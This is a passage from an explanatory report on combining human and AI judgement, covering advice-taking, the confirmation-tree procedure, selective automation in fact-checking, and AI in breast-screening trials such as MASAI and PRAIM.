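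Whether someone can do that depends on their discrimination, which is how well they tell right advice from wrong, and their response bias, which is how readily they accept advice that contradicts their own answer, whether it is right or wrong. Two people can discriminate equally well while one leans towards accepting the advice and the other towards keeping their own answer.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives each a number. It first converts r and w into z-scores, which are positions on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Discrimination, written d′, is then

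d′ = z(r) − z(w)

and response bias is

c = −½ [z(r) + z(w)].

A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means a leaning towards rejecting advice.

With the averages above, advised people adopt 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63. They discriminate poorly and lean strongly towards their own answer. If each tiebreaker answer that matched the AI's counts as an acceptance, tiebreakers accept 71% of the AI's right answers and 53% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of −0.31.

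So the tiebreakers were barely better than advised people at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Berger and colleagues blame both weak discrimination and too little use of advice, but in these pooled figures, too little use of advice accounts for nearly all of the tree's advantage. If advised people discriminated as poorly as before but accepted advice as often as the tiebreakers in effect did, they would get about 20.7 of the 34 disagreements right, compared with 21.0 for the tree. Pooling may hide differences between tasks, however.

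Two of the datasets illustrate this. For fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice. For the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, and people's response bias was already close to neutral, so only a large improvement in discrimination would have closed the gap. The model correctly predicted which procedure would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

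### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Both formulas assume that people and AI err independently. If a person is right 69% of the time and an AI 77%, independent errors would leave both wrong in about seven cases in 100, and the tree would be about 81% accurate. In the averages, both are wrong in about ten cases in 100, and these shared mistakes lower the tree's accuracy by about four points, to 77%.

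The formula also shows when the tree can beat the AI alone. With independent errors, it does so only if

p < h² ÷ [h² + (1 − h)²].

The right-hand side is the chance that two people who give the same answer are correct, because two people have to agree against the AI to overrule it. For people who are right 69% of the time, the limit is 83%. The AI in these datasets averaged 77%, so the tree should have beaten it comfortably. It did not, because the people who overruled the AI tended to make the same mistakes.

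A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), applied the procedure to six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and rearrest. The procedure was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people. In five of the six, two people's answers were more similar to each other than a person's answers were to the AI's.

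*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models also make similar errors in forecasting. It tested prompts that told the model to correct for human errors, reason against the human view or look at different information. None reliably made the model's errors differ enough from people's.

Shared mistakes matter most when the first person and the AI agree, because nobody checks their answer. Based on the averages, they agree in 66 cases out of 100 and are wrong in ten of those, or 15%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating agreement between a person and an AI as independent confirmation when the two rely on overlapping information. A manager who sees matching answers from a doctor and a program could easily make this mistake.

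Showing people the AI's answers makes the overlap worse. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI systems. Groups of three unaided people voting together were right on 62.5% of 3,957 questions, and the language model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

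When people saw three possible answers from the model with reasons for each, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When the AI Gemini instead split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers, overall accuracy was higher, at 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell by a similar amount. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. Still, they suggest that a person who has seen the AI's answers has less to add to them.

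When independent answers differ, someone still has to decide which to believe. The researchers tried hundreds of combinations of confidence scores and rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's. On average, even the best rule for each combination scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The tree does not need a confidence score, but it requires a second person.

Replacing that second person with another AI would be cheaper, but the second AI would be more likely than a person to repeat the first one's mistake. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more closely correlated with each other (0.60) than people's errors were with a model's (0.41).

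### Who should break the tie

People in the tree must be good at the task, though they don't have to be good at judging advice. If they do no better than a coin flip, the formula for the tree's accuracy reduces to ¼ + p/2, where p is the AI's accuracy, so even with an AI that is right 87% of the time, the tree is right only 68.5% of the time. This is roughly what happened with the hotel reviews. All three conditions in which explained advice beat the tree came from that task. In one of them, people saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy and outscored the tree by six points.

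Berger and colleagues sorted participants into thirds by unaided accuracy in the datasets where the same people had worked both with and without advice. The table shows how many points the tree gained or lost compared with giving advice to the first person.

| First person | Low-performing tiebreaker | Middling tiebreaker | High-performing tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
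| Middling performer | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

When the tiebreaker was weak, the tree did worse than AI advice, no matter who judged first. Berger and colleagues therefore recommend letting junior staff judge first and saving senior staff for disputes.

These gains may be overstated. The researchers ranked people by their unaided answers and then used the same answers in the tree, so someone who did well by luck counted as a high performer and also contributed those lucky answers as a tiebreaker. In one skin cancer dataset, each dermatologist had judged only about 15 images without help, so luck could have had a large effect on the rankings. An organisation that chose tiebreakers by past results would probably see a smaller benefit.

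### What the second opinion costs

The results section of *Beyond AI advice* reports that 22% to 49% of cases need a tiebreaker, while its discussion and cost table give the low end as 20%. The average is about 34%. Compared with giving one person AI advice, an organisation therefore needs about 34 more judgements per 100 cases and gets between four and five more correct answers, or one for every seven or eight extra judgements. That may be worthwhile for cancer diagnosis but not for sorting book reviews.

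According to the companion paper, the expected number of people per case is

2 − [hp + (1 − h)(1 − p)],

where the part in brackets is the chance that the first person and the AI agree. The cost is therefore high when people are weak, since someone who guesses disagrees with the AI half the time. The hotel reviews needed a tiebreaker in 49% of cases, the most of any dataset, from people who could contribute almost nothing.

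The tree also used more labour than the advised arrangement, about 1.34 people per case compared with one. An organisation could instead use that extra labour to get a second opinion when, for example, an advised person rejects the AI's recommendation. Berger and colleagues did not test such an alternative, so some of the tree's gain may come from having more people rather than from keeping their judgements separate.

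The tree saves work where two people already judge every case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* compared the tree with a vote in which two people judge and a third settles disagreements. Replacing the second person with an AI cut the number of human judgements by 28% to 44% and raised accuracy by 2.3 to 10.4 points. In theory, the tree beats such a vote whenever the AI is more accurate than the average person.

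An organisation can also influence the final answer by adjusting the AI's threshold for answering "yes". If the threshold is so low that the AI always answers "yes", the final answer is "no" only when both people say "no". If it is so high that the AI always answers "no", the final answer is "yes" only when both people say "yes". A hospital worried about missing tumours could choose a low threshold, and an investor worried about bad purchases could choose a high one. Thresholds in between shift the balance between false positives and false negatives less drastically.

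### Tiebreakers at work

In the ten datasets, the tiebreakers were ordinary participants who did not know that researchers would later use their answers to break ties. A real tiebreaker would know that there had been a disagreement and might also see who had given which answer.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a similar procedure with real arbitrators on past mammograms from 45,602 women. An AI replaced the second of two readers, and pairs of specialists settled the disputed cases after seeing the first reader's decision and the AI's marks on the images. The specialists overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had wrongly flagged a woman without cancer. But they also overruled 93 correct flags, mostly for cancers that became apparent only later, which lost most of the AI's advantage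 in early detection.

Arbitrations rose by 53%. The AI still saved an estimated 40% of reading time, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. A tiebreak that involves a discussion between two specialists takes much longer than the single extra answer in the formula.

Arbitrators may also hold the AI's opinion to a different standard from a colleague's. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a Swedish screening trial in which 14.2% of the women flagged only by a radiologist were recalled after a consensus discussion, compared with 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Yet 22% of the recalled women whom the AI had flagged had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those whom a radiologist had flagged. Every 1,000 AI flags therefore led to about 46 recalls and ten cancers found, while every 1,000 radiologist flags led to 142 recalls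 and about five cancers found. Arbitrators may have dismissed some cancers that the AI had detected, although these figures don't show how many.

A working clinic can hide the AI's opinion from readers while they decide. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a live study in which neither the two readers nor the arbitrator could see the AI's opinion. A panel of senior readers looked at the AI's marks only when the AI favoured recall and the first readers or arbitrator had decided against it.

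People might also work less carefully once they know that a tiebreaker exists, as the monitors did when they shared a task with a partner. By the formula, with people at 69% and the AI at 77%, the tree's gain of 4.45 points would disappear if everyone became between five and six points less accurate. Less careful first judgements would also produce more disagreements, and so more work for the tiebreaker. If disagreement brings delay or an awkward conversation, the first person may start to give the answer they expect from the AI, and the organisation would then have one judgement where it believes it has two. No experiment on the tree has tested for either effect.

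An organisation could guard against both by hiding the two earlier answers from the tiebreaker and by mixing in some cases on which the person and the AI agreed, so that the tiebreaker could not assume every case was in dispute. Checking one agreement in 20 would add only about three judgements per 100 cases and give the organisation some idea of how often the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

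## Choosing which cases a person sees: an experiment in fact-checking

The confirmation tree requires a person to judge every case, including those the AI almost never gets wrong. An organisation could avoid much of this work by letting the AI decide some cases alone. It would then have three options for each case: let the AI decide, let a person decide without the AI's help, or let a person decide after seeing the AI's prediction. Breast-screening programmes that use AI to sort mammograms face a similar choice.

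In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a method for choosing which cases a person sees and tested it on 3,501 people who checked facts online. An August 2026 revision adds estimates for a much stronger AI.

### One curve instead of many trials

An organisation could try out different rules and keep the best, but there are too many to try. The AI could decide alone whenever it is 70% sure, or 80%, or 90%. People could see its exact prediction, a coloured light or nothing. The method avoids most of these trials by measuring how well people do at each level of the AI's confidence. For statements that are either true or false, it works like this:

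1. Calibrate the AI on past cases with known answers, so that 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true really are true.
2. Show people the AI's predictions across the whole range and record how often they answer correctly at each level. This gives a curve, V(x), where x is the AI's stated probability that the statement is true.
3. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone. If the AI answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" when it is below, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
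4. Give each case to whichever does better.

The accuracy at each level is then

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x},

and averaging W over all the AI's predictions gives the accuracy of the whole arrangement. Economists call a quantity like V a sufficient statistic. A designer who knows it does not need a theory of how people search, reason or get bored, because the curve already includes the effects of all that.

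The table applies the method to 100 imaginary statements, using three points from the curve that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Statements | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides after seeing the prediction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 15 | 11.4 | 11.0 | AI |
| 57% | 30 | 17.1 | 19.2 | Person |
| 81% | 55 | 44.6 | 43.5 | AI |
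| Total | 100 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 75.2 with the better choice each time |

People and AI are almost equally accurate overall, but they do well on different statements. Splitting the work between them produces about two more correct answers and leaves people with only 30 statements to judge.

Someone who used the predictions perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it. If V(x) falls below the AI's accuracy, people are making a mistake, and letting the AI decide avoids it.

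The curve also suggests that people should see exact predictions. It was roughly U-shaped, with people more accurate at both ends than in the middle, and with such a curve, making the predictions any less precise lowers average accuracy. If people knew only that about 65% of all the statements were true, the curve implies that they would get 67.3% right, compared with 73.5% when they saw exact predictions. Some earlier research, by contrast, found that people worked harder and did better with a less precise AI.

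All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see, and not on which cases it is shown for. That assumption could fail in the extreme case where a person has exactly the same information as the AI. If the screen shows 50% for a set of statements and that information gives no clue about any of them, the person can only guess. But the screen could also show 50% for a mixed set where the information makes clear which half are true and which half are false, and the person would then get every one right. The assumption is therefore risky when people and AI draw on the same information, and Agarwal and colleagues ran a second round of their experiment partly to check it.

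### The fact-checking experiment

The statements came from a database of claims that annotators had written from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. GPT-4o supplied the predictions without internet access, while participants could search the web. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy, and they saw the right answer after every statement. Many earlier experiments lacked such incentives and feedback.

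In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true while seeing an AI's prediction. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have scored 73.3%. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, its prediction was no better than a guess, but people got 62% right. When its prediction was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

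In September, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five rules, in random order. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*) had committed to specific rules before this round began, so they could not adjust the rules to suit the results. The table adds full automation for comparison. Statements that the AI decided count as zero seconds of human time.

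| Rule | Accuracy expected from the July curve | Accuracy in September | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People decide everything, without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with exact predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with predictions rounded to three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
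| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The best rule let people decide only when the AI's prediction lay between 33% and 69%. It was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people every prediction, and took 55% less of their time. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than full automation, but took people 20 seconds per statement, or about 21 minutes for each extra correct answer. That would be a lot of time to spend on trivia, but not on a claim that could ruin someone's reputation. Showing people every prediction took 45 seconds per statement and was one point less accurate than the AI alone.

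Almost all of the gain came from choosing which cases people saw. Showing them the AI's predictions on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best possible way for a computer to combine the AI's prediction with each participant's stated probability. That method would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the simple split.

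If a law or policy requires a person to make every decision, the predictions become valuable, since they raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3% in the experiment. Rounding them to three levels did no harm.

The July curve predicted the September results to within 1.6 points under every rule. The largest error came when people had no predictions and did better than expected, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people. This is a mild form of the shared knowledge that the method assumes is absent.

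On the cases the AI decides, selective automation keeps all of the AI's correct answers and all of its mistakes, so under-reliance disappears and over-reliance is total. People do not learn to rely on AI more wisely. The method still helped here because, on those cases, people would have rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. But it works only while the AI's probabilities remain accurate, which could change as the material does. To detect this, an organisation would still need to check a sample of the automated cases, which no one otherwise reviews.

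### Too little weight on the AI, and less work

People also worked less when they could see the AI's predictions. They used outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 69% without predictions. Most of the reduction came where the AI was confident. When the AI gave a statement more than a 75% chance of being true, seeing the prediction cut the time spent on it by seven seconds. When the AI's estimate was between 25% and 75%, seeing it cut the time by only about one second.

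People often overruled the AI even when it looked sure, and when they overruled its confident predictions, they were wrong more often than right. People who ease off because the AI looks sure might be expected to accept its answer instead. The behaviour resembles the response bias of the advised people in the confirmation-tree datasets, who also leaned towards their own answers.

The two findings are compatible because deciding how hard to search is separate from deciding how much to trust the results. Someone who sees a prediction of 85% may do a quick search instead of a thorough one. If the search turns up something that seems to contradict the statement, they may give it more weight than a quick search justifies.

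Agarwal and colleagues identify this overconfidence as the main cause. In the July round, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The errors were worst among people who had not used outside sources.

A simple model separates overconfidence from distrust of the AI. It works with odds, which are the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

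final odds = (AI's odds)^b × (odds from the person's own evidence)^c.

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the correct values are b = 1 and c = 1. The participants' estimated values were b = 0.8 and c = 1.6, so they gave the AI's prediction slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much.

Suppose the AI rates a statement 75% likely to be true, while a person's own evidence, properly understood, makes it 30% likely.

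| How the person weighs the evidence | Resulting probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly (b = 1, c = 1) | 56% | True |
| As participants did (b = 0.8, c = 1.6) | 38% | False |
| Full weight on the AI, but still overconfident (b = 1, c = 1.6) | 44% | False |
| Too little weight on the AI, but not overconfident (b = 0.8, c = 1) | 51% | True |

In this example, the person would reach the right answer by trusting their own evidence less, but not by trusting the AI more. Across the whole experiment, removing overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, and removing the neglect of the AI by only 0.1. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone weighs evidence by the same rule, so the relative size of these two effects is less certain than the accuracy results.

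The reduced effort did much less damage. According to the same analysis, it lowered the chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer by about 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

Participants were also probably not being complacent when they worked less. They knew that the predictions were well calibrated, and when the AI was confident, they would have scored higher by copying its answer without doing any research. Checking less was therefore sensible, but overruling the AI on the basis of a little research was a mistake.

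A designer could try to correct for this by exaggerating the predictions, for example by displaying 100% whenever the AI is at least 75% sure that a statement is true. Agarwal and colleagues expected 73.5% accuracy with honest predictions. They calculated that the exaggeration would appear to raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took the inflated numbers at face value. Once people learned what "100%" meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration removes useful detail.

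### What a stronger AI changes

Because the curve describes people, the researchers could combine it with a newer model's predictions without rerunning the experiment. They did so for GPT-5.6 Sol, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | AI decides everything | People decide everything, with predictions | Best split | Share that people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
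| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, letting people make every decision with the AI's help is slightly more accurate than full automation. With Sol, it lowers accuracy by more than three points because people overrule an AI that is now usually right. The best split still sends people about one statement in seven, but on most of those a person is barely better than the AI. An organisation would pay for 139 human judgements per 1,000 statements and get three or four more correct answers.

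These are calculations, and they assume that people respond to a given probability from Sol exactly as they did to the same number from GPT-4o. The database also contains some bad labels. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found a wrong or ambiguous label in 12, so Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

### Radiologists with the same choice

Amateurs checking trivia may not behave like professionals. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. The experimenters varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They defined the correct answer as the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most of the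 conditions have no definitive test.

The AI agreed with that standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, and they took about 4% longer to read each case. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

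In a similar model of how people weigh evidence, the radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88. Unlike the fact-checkers, they gave their own evidence about the right weight and heavily discounted the AI's. The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. This remains a guess, because it rests on one experiment with each group, and the tasks were different.

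However, discounting the AI cannot explain why its predictions did harm, because a person who adjusts their estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues could fit their data better by assuming that the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

This mistake can make someone adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition, a radiologist sees a shadow and estimates 60%, and the AI predicts 40%. Because 40% is higher than 20%, the radiologist takes the prediction as further evidence of the condition and raises the estimate. But the AI's prediction was probably based on the same shadow, so its lower figure is a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the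 AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where ideal reasoning would have lowered them.

The researchers then worked out the best division of labour for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. Even if missing a case were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half of the cases, and they would read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction.

### When the AI's evidence is not new

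*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* offers a rival account based on this mistake, known as correlation neglect. Suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the evidence, and a doctor and an AI each arrive at 75% from exactly the same evidence. The right conclusion is still 75%, but a doctor who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies odds of three to one by three to one and ends up at 90%.

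The model describes a person estimating a quantity, and measures the quality of evidence by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared errors are:

- person alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_A)
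- person with AI: 1 ÷ T + 2λτ_A ÷ T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears if the AI's evidence is entirely new. Comparing the formulas shows that the AI helps the person only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

Even a weak AI helps if less than half of its evidence overlaps with the person's, but a weak AI does harm if more than half overlaps. The next table shows which arrangement has the smallest error when prior knowledge is as precise as the person's evidence. The numbers are the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

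| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | Below 3.1 | Above 3.1 |
| 50% | Never | Below 1.4 | Above 1.4 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

So automation beats assistance sooner when the overlap is large, and in this model it always does eventually if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This follows from the model's assumption that people do not allow correctly for the overlap. A person who did would never do worse with the AI than the AI does alone, though their time might still cost more than the improvement was worth.

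Correlation neglect explains the radiologists' results better than the fact-checkers'. Participants who judged statements without the AI gave probabilities that were only weakly correlated with its predictions (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones). Treating their own judgments and the AI's predictions as independent was therefore nearly correct, and overconfidence accounts for most of the fact-checkers' errors. The radiologists and their AI used the same image, and only a model that included correlation neglect reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. Neither experiment measured λ directly, so the thresholds in the table remain untested.

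The sufficient-statistic method's main assumption typically fails when people and AI share much of their evidence, so a curve measured under one rule may not hold under another. An organisation in that position should test its chosen rule directly before relying on it.

In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring, an author of both experiments, proposes reducing overlap by training AI to focus on information that people are not already using, even if the resulting tool is not the most accurate on its own. Until such tools exist, an organisation can avoid double-counting by hiding the AI's predictions on the cases it sends to people. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding them reduced accuracy by at most a fraction of a percentage point.

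## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Several experiments on breast screening show that radiologists can also give them too much. While screening hundreds of thousands of women, health services have also tried out complete sets of rules for dividing the work between radiologists and AI.

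### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

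| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Copying every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These radiologists had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

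All three groups also disagreed with about one in five of the AI's correct suggestions. If an inexperienced radiologist with the same error rates used an AI that was wrong in only five cases out of 100, they would get about 19 cases wrong despite a correct suggestion and four wrong after an incorrect one. With an AI this accurate, under-reliance would cause more errors than over-reliance, although the experiment is famous for its evidence of over-reliance.

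The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. A pilot study published in July 2026 by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged 60 cases without help and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell to 39%, from 71% unaided. When the AI marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of those cases, up from 21% without help.

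A false mark shows the reader where to look, but checking for a missed cancer means searching the whole image. The marks also carried scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they would otherwise have found suspicious.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded only a small drop in attention to the cancers the AI had missed, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, which seems too little to explain such a large fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at the right place but assumed it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

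False alarms mislead some people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that overstated the danger. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

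Wrong AI advice can also change how a doctor manages a patient without changing how they grade the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, some participants graded a mammogram correctly although the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of these cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI, which an audit of the grades alone would have missed.

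These experiments contained many more AI errors than would normally occur in a screening clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs, while randomised trials support the benefits for detection. The largest trial in the review took place in Sweden.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

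European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish trial, known as MASAI, an AI decided which women needed the second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads mammograms with scores from 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
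3. The radiologists can see the score from the start, both in their list of cases and on the screen with the image.
4. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marks suspicious areas. The software hides these marks at first, and radiologists turn them on at the end of their reading.
5. The radiologist either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. Difficult cases can go to a meeting of two radiologists, who decide together.

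The instructions also required radiologists to recall women with roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm.

Hiding the marks resembles the "answering first" step in the meal experiment, because the radiologist searches the image before seeing where the AI found something. But the radiologist has already seen the score and knows from it how worried to be. Hernström and colleagues showed the score first on purpose and call the intended effect a "beneficial bias". Cancer is rare in screening, and people tend to miss things they seldom find. A high score should make radiologists search harder, and a low one should make them less likely to recall a healthy woman.

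The same bias could cause harm if the AI gives a cancer a low score. Only one radiologist then sees the image, and the low score gives that radiologist reason to expect little. About 93% of the women in the AI group had a score below 10 or, in a few cases, no score because the software failed. Cancers that appear between screenings are therefore an important test of the procedure.

### What the trial found

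The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026. The table combines them with the earlier results on recalls and workload.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
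| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms (healthy women recalled) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but this difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

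The higher share of cancers found needs careful interpretation. The two percentages match the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the ones diagnosed later. About 82 cancers were diagnosed later in the AI group and about 93 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the remaining 65 may be slow cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them harms the patient. Chance may also have put more women with cancer in the AI group. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

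Encouragingly, most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more low-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts than the other group. But radiologists with AI found fewer lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a good overall result could hide a weakness of this kind.

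The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the AI's highest-risk group, even though the instructions favoured recall. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists need the final say to keep false alarms low. The recall rate doesn't show how well the radiologists chose, because the published figures do not include the number of cleared women who had cancer.

### A safety net in Germany

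Germany's PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI.

The AI tagged the roughly 57% of mammograms it found least suspicious as "normal," and radiologists who used it could see the tag in their list of cases. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it acted as a safety net. The radiologist first read the image without help. If they called it normal, an alert showed the location of the suspicious area, and they had to reconsider.

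| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists per woman | One, or two for the highest scores | Two |
| Shown before reading | Risk score | "Normal" tag on the least suspicious cases |
| Shown after reading | Marks on the image | Alert, if the radiologist called a highly suspicious case normal |
| Who decided whether to use AI | Random assignment | The radiologist |

Like the confirmation tree, the alert escalates a case when the AI and the radiologist disagree, but here the same radiologist decides again. It appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Only two or three years of follow-up can show how many of those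 women had cancer, and therefore how much under-reliance remained.

After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rates, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, did not differ significantly.

The adjustment matters a great deal because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing their software. Some read the tagged cases with the AI, then switched to their usual program, which had better tools for examining suspicious images. This left the comparison group with more suspicious cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis.

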